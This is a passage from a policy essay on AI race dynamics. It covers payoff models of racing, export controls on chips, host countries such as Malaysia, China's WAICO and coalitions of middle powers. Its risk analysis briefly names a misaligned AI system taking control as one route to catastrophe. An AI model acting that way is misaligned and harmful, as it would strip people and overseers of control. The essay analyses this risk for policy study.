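When pressure intensifies a race, the race can worsen other disputes. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. This was one moderator's judgement in a game, but the connection is plausible because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

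Pressure can slow a race by removing something developers need, as the restrictions on overseas computing may be doing, or by reducing the reward for moving fast. It can also give the leader more time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the teams are bitter enemies and know each other's capabilities, setting the runner-up back so that the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. This works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety.

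The threat of sabotage could slow everyone's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this would probably be safer than an international arms race, but that someone could still build a misaligned system.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a state's interests, even if it is likely to win. They begin with payoffs like those in the prisoner's dilemma above, then question the reward a state gets for racing when its rival does not.

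Their first objection is that AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely separate ways. A misaligned system could take control, or people could misuse one that works as intended. A rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could weaken institutions until they collapse, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Completely solving alignment would remove the first risk but still leave about a 19% chance of catastrophe from the others.

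Many of the remedies are political, and laws and treaties are harder to speed up than software development. Even technical safety research suffers in a race. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

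Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. A system two generations ahead might not let its owner dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the project before the gap widened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This step is weaker than it sounds, because a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Caution and haste are both worth 3 if the rival is careful, but if the rival hurries, caution is worth 0 and haste is worth 1. They also claim that a state can influence what its rival does, and their argument needs this claim. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to be careful if the state is careful, but only 30% likely if the state hurries. Caution is then worth 2.4 on average and haste 1.6. On this view,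 racing is partly self-fulfilling, since a state that hurries because it expects its rival to hurry makes that outcome more likely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a US effort to get there first could provoke China into racing. The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, and Alibaba has said that it is pursuing superintelligence, but a company's ambitions don't show that the Chinese government has made superintelligence a national project.

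Talk of a race can lower safety standards even when it is unclear whether a race exists. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use the supposed race with China to justify weaker safety limits for military systems. They say these weaker limits give adversaries more faults to exploit. They contrast this with the Cold War, when the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop strict methods for setting acceptable risks during a real arms race.

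Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at no more than 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies.

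Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, as alternatives to racing. Cooperation could begin with joint safety research and common testing rules, then extend to limits on development, with inspections to verify compliance and sanctions for violations. Deterrence along the lines of MAIM might help for a while, but they doubt that it could last. Better algorithms would eventually allow developers to build dangerous systems without large data centres, and the threat of attacks could lead to nuclear war. They don't say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

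### The case for keeping a safer leader ahead

The opposing argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better if the most careful developer, or a democratic country, gets there first. A developer or country with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a problem without falling behind, and can influence the standards others adopt. Safety researchers may also need the most capable models, to study and to help with their work.

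Some also argue that moving faster could make the world more stable. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, that is one reason to shorten it. But doing so would also leave less time to negotiate and to test safeguards.

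The models partly support the argument for a safer leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large, publicly known lead allows the leader to be safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader can be in more danger from a hostile rival just behind it than from one that has caught up. A lead of a few months over a rival that feels threatened may therefore be too small to allow the leader to be safe, while putting it in more danger than if the two were level. Among publicly released AI models, the American lead has been no larger than a few months.

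The benefit of keeping a safer developer ahead also depends on how much danger the extra competition creates. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, a careless one has a 20% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%. If the careful developer invests more and raises its chance of winning to 70%, the risk falls to 9.5%. But if the added competition makes both developers hurry, and each one's risk rises by five percentage points, the overall risk is 14.5%. In this example, keeping the careful developer ahead lowers the overall risk only if hurrying adds less than three points to each developer's risk.

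Outsiders can't measure those three points, and each leading developer has a reason to believe it is the careful one. A leader could make a more convincing case by saying in advance how much of its lead it would give up to fix a dangerous fault, and letting independent evaluators check whether it did. OpenAI has given up several weeks to make repairs, but Anthropic hasn't said how much it would give up.

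## Third parties: who helps and who blocks the pressure

Developers in a race depend on chips, data centres and customers in many countries. When a government tries to coerce a developer, companies and governments elsewhere can reduce the developer's losses or add to them.

In the basic example, refusing made sanctions of 100 more likely by 40 percentage points. The threat was worth 40, so a developer that would lose 30 by complying gave in. Suppose third parties replace 40% of what the sanctions take away, for instance by renting the developer other chips. H falls from 100 to 60, the threat is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24, and so the developer refuses. Replacing more than 25% would be enough to change its decision.

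Third parties can also strengthen a threat. If a second government adds sanctions worth 50 on the same terms, H rises to 150 and the threat is worth 60. If the second government doesn't tie its sanctions to the same demand, the threat is still worth 40.

A third party can also reduce what a developer loses by complying. Suppose substitutes have cut the threat to 24 and a large customer offers to pay 10 more for a model that has passed safety tests. The developer's loss from complying would fall from 30 to 20, which is less than the threat, so it would give in.

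### Chip suppliers and their governments

Nvidia loses customers whenever the US government tightens export rules, and it has usually opposed such changes. In January 2025 it called new limits on worldwide chip sales "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It later lobbied against restrictions on renting chips remotely, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

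Nvidia seems to resist restrictions while officials are drafting them, then cooperate once its own position is at risk. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese firms, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of them to China, which the company denies. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. When the US government restricted overseas computing a few days later, Nvidia held back more shipments than the rule required.

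Some suppliers are harder to replace than Nvidia. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, including Nvidia's. Both would earn more if they could sell freely to China, but their governments have mostly supported the US controls. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in April 2025 it extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment. Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export blacklist in June 2025. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and has since joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains described in Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. US senators are still considering how to align allied controls more closely with American ones, which suggests they see gaps.

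How long such a restriction lasts depends on how quickly the target can find a substitute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that a supplier's power depends on its market share, how much stock customers hold, how long they need to test a replacement, and whether they would have to rewrite their software. The share of supply that third parties or Chinese suppliers can replace may therefore start near zero and grow over several years.

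Chinese chips already replace some of what Nvidia sells. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, Alibaba said its own chips could run the model, and engineers had also adapted it to run on Huawei's. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used for training.

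*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated this dispute with AI agents playing governments and companies. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members, and those playing ASML, TSMC, Japan and South Korea joined the Western side. The researchers had given each agent the documented record of the actor it played, so the result mostly projects past behaviour forward. When they required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members, and one idea that emerged was trading computing for safety commitments.

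### Countries that host the data centres

Malaysia has earned a lot from Chinese developers' need for foreign computing. Industry sources estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia allows its cloud partners there to do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers. Data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion.

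Malaysia has nevertheless mostly cooperated with the United States. Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country in July 2025, when US officials were drafting limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. After the November 2026 rule, its second finance minister said "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). When the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on November 24, Malaysia told data-centre operators not to serve them (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)).

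Malaysia had good reasons to comply. The bank CIMB estimated that the curbs would lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, a modest loss compared with losing access to American chips altogether. American customers may also replace some of the Chinese ones, because the rule exempts qualifying US companies from the new shipping licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) quotes analysts who expect demand to shift towards those US companies. Companies that served Chinese customers may still lose heavily.

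A government that is willing to help may lack the information it needs. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of data-centre operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry plans to require disclosure, but the government doesn't expect to bring its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027. Existing operators have only until about mid-February to get US licences. Some operators rent out only buildings and power, so they may not know who is using the chips. Singapore inspected Megaspeed together with US agents, but later said it had received little information from the United States for its own investigation.

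Malaysia's experience also shows a problem with assurance. Malaysia tightened its controls in 2025, but 16 months later the US government still put it on the list of countries that need licences. US officials may have concluded that the permits hadn't worked. But if a host country expects restrictions however carefully it polices its data centres, it has less reason to pay for the policing.

### Businesses that rely on Chinese models

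Many American companies use Chinese models and would lose from a ban on them. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash, Perplexity and the coding company Cursor. MacCarthy also cites an analyst who says Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. According to Global Times, six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in July were Chinese, and Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year.

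These figures probably overstate how much businesses in general depend on Chinese models. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A download also doesn't mean that anyone used the model for serious work.

Heavy use of K3 doesn't necessarily protect Moonshot from sanctions either. A business that downloads K3 and runs it on its own computers usually pays Moonshot nothing, so it replaces little of the revenue or computing power that sanctions take away. These businesses' influence on the US government matters more. In July, almost 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator, urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Such lobbying makes a ban politically harder and so lowers p.

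MacCarthy instead proposes raising safety standards through the companies that distribute models. The US government would require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed safety tests before hosting it. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and would also apply to American models. A Chinese developer could then keep its American users by making its model safer, an option that the July threats over copying did not give. People could still download a rejected model from a site in another country, so the rule would do more to influence developers who want American business customers than to keep dangerous models from criminals.

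### Governments that fear being shut out

Many governments worry less about Chinese AI than about losing access to AI. On July 16, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the signatories, which include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and ten African countries, among them Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

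WAICO offers its members training, joint research and help in finding AI suppliers. Its agreement also mentions reducing risks, but WAICO has no permanent independent body of technical experts, according to Anna Sytnik's article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Each member has one vote, and a two-thirds majority decides if members can't reach consensus. China therefore can't dictate decisions by voting alone, but it may still have a lot of influence because the headquarters is in Shanghai and the agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor can provide.

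Pakistan's complaint to the UN Security Council in September came from the same worry. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that if a few actors set the pace of AI development while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran made a similar complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" at WAICO's first summit. Iran has been under American sanctions for decades, so its objection is weak evidence of a concern about AI in particular.

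Pakistan objected to a few companies or governments making the decisions, not to safety limits. Dar called for guardrails and confidence-building measures, and wanted humans to control how fast AI capabilities grow. Some WAICO members have used pressure themselves. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January to protect their citizens, and Malaysia is now helping to enforce American chip controls. Such members are unlikely to defend a Chinese developer in every dispute, but they may resist a demand that seems designed to keep AI under American control.

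Suppose a country that joined a campaign for safety tests would gain 5 from having fewer accidents but lose 12 from reduced access to Chinese models and investment, so it stays out. If the campaign also offered it computing and tested models worth 10, it would gain 3 overall by joining. It might also ask for a say in the tests, since Dar's complaint was about who decides.

### Penalising those who don't join in

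A government can also try to force third parties to help through *secondary measures*, which penalise them for dealing with the target or for refusing to join the pressure. The November rule threatens such measures. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them or add entities to its blacklist.

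The yielding condition applies to third parties too. Suppose a country earns 20 from hosting Chinese developers and would lose 80 if the United States carried out a threat to cut off its chips. If continuing to host them raises the chance of a cutoff by 50 percentage points, the added expected loss is 40, which is more than the 20 it earns, so it stops hosting them. The same threat would fail against a country that could get most of its chips elsewhere, or that expected to lose American chips anyway.

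The US State Department has drafted a broader threat. Its letter, which Reuters obtained, would warn 35 countries that they could lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also joined China's. All 35 had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send the letter.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Expelling it would show that the threat was serious, but Pax Silica exists partly to secure critical minerals, and Kazakhstan has large reserves. Expulsion may also be a mild penalty, because the coalition is non-binding and mainly offers shared investment opportunities. Loyalty to Pax Silica doesn't guarantee better treatment. The November rule requires licences for chip shipments to both Singapore, which takes part in Pax Silica, and Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO.

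The draft letter also has little to do with unsafe AI, because it would penalise a country for joining an organisation whether or not that country hosted or used a dangerous system. China's agreement doesn't forbid its members from joining the American group, so China can present itself as the side that leaves them a choice. China would weaken that claim if it went ahead with restrictions on foreign access to its most advanced models.

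Secondary measures reduce other countries' goodwill, which affects whether they choose to depend on American technology. MacCarthy argues that the June order against Fable and Mythos will make it hard to persuade these countries to give up Chinese models, because they have seen the US government make American ones unavailable overnight. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year to a foreign company and a downloaded Chinese one is worth 8. If the company sees a 10% chance each year that the US government will cut it off, and a sudden loss of service would cost it 30, the American model is worth only 7 a year on average. The company chooses the Chinese model, and the US government is then less able to threaten that company later.

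A government could limit this damage by penalising only conduct that increases a specific danger. For example, it might threaten a data centre operator with penalties for helping to train a model whose developer had skipped agreed safety tests, and drop the threat once the developer ran them. Countries could then keep trading with China and belong to any organisation they liked.

### Can middle powers press the larger ones?

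The two countries that lead in AI might both deploy unsafe systems. Middle powers, states with substantial economies or influence that can't match either of them alone, have begun to look for ways to respond together. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called for measures to control the most advanced models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action".

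Middle powers can't outbuild the leaders in AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But middle powers do have customers for AI products. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI products to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar coalition of democracies, partly because it predicts that chip controls will stop working as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

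Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, including 3 from one middle power and 35 from a coalition of them, and must run tests costing 10 to sell in any of these markets. It would leave the single country rather than run the tests, but it would run them to stay in the coalition's markets. A threat to close markets can therefore work when middle powers make it together, even if it would fail coming from one of them. If the coalition instead asked the developer to stop building a system it valued at 500, losing 35 a year would probably not change its mind. Closing the market also would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

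Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a coalition that would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then impose penalties together, starting with export controls and rising to full economic isolation, and would claim a right to self-defence in extreme cases. Because every penalty would be set out in advance, a developing or small European country would not have to face retaliation alone.

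Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan honest about what success would take but impossible to sell. The plan gives members no way to back out gradually, and the first to defect could expect a large reward. The United States could offer one member cheap computing and threaten another with tariffs. Leicht also doubts that the EU would fully enforce its existing AI law if it seriously burdened American developers, because they could ask their government for help. The State Department's defence of xAI against Britain supports that doubt, although X still changed Grok.

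A coalition's risk of failure grows quickly as its members become less reliable. Suppose a coalition of ten equal members needs at least eight to hold firm. If each member independently has a 90% chance of holding firm, the coalition succeeds about 93% of the time. If American pressure lowers each member's chance to 70%, the coalition succeeds only about 38% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one defection makes the next more likely.

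A few middle powers have stronger leverage, because no other country could quickly replace the Netherlands or Taiwan if they stopped supplying the chip industry. Leicht accepts that this leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". A cutoff would also work slowly, since American and Chinese developers would keep the chips they already have. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, depends on specialised foreign suppliers, including American ones, so the United States could retaliate against its supply chain. Taiwan would also be opposing the country it relies on for its defence.

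Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers could preserve some leverage by building up industries that powerful AI will need, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors. That would take years and might help speed up AI development in the meantime.

Others think the two leaders have to be involved from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. States with particular leverage over AI might later get a seat on its governing council. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency in 2027 to promote global safeguards, but needs the support of both countries. Involving both avoids a confrontation that middle powers would probably lose, but it also lets either leader block the result.

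Middle powers seem to have enough leverage to win demands, such as product testing or accident reporting, that cost a developer less than losing access to their markets. The Grok case offers some support for this, because two countries with no leading AI company helped to get a feature changed. A coalition of middle powers could begin by requiring every developer that sells in its markets to report serious incidents to all its members. Before making harder demands, it would learn from this whether its members stay together when the United States or China objects.
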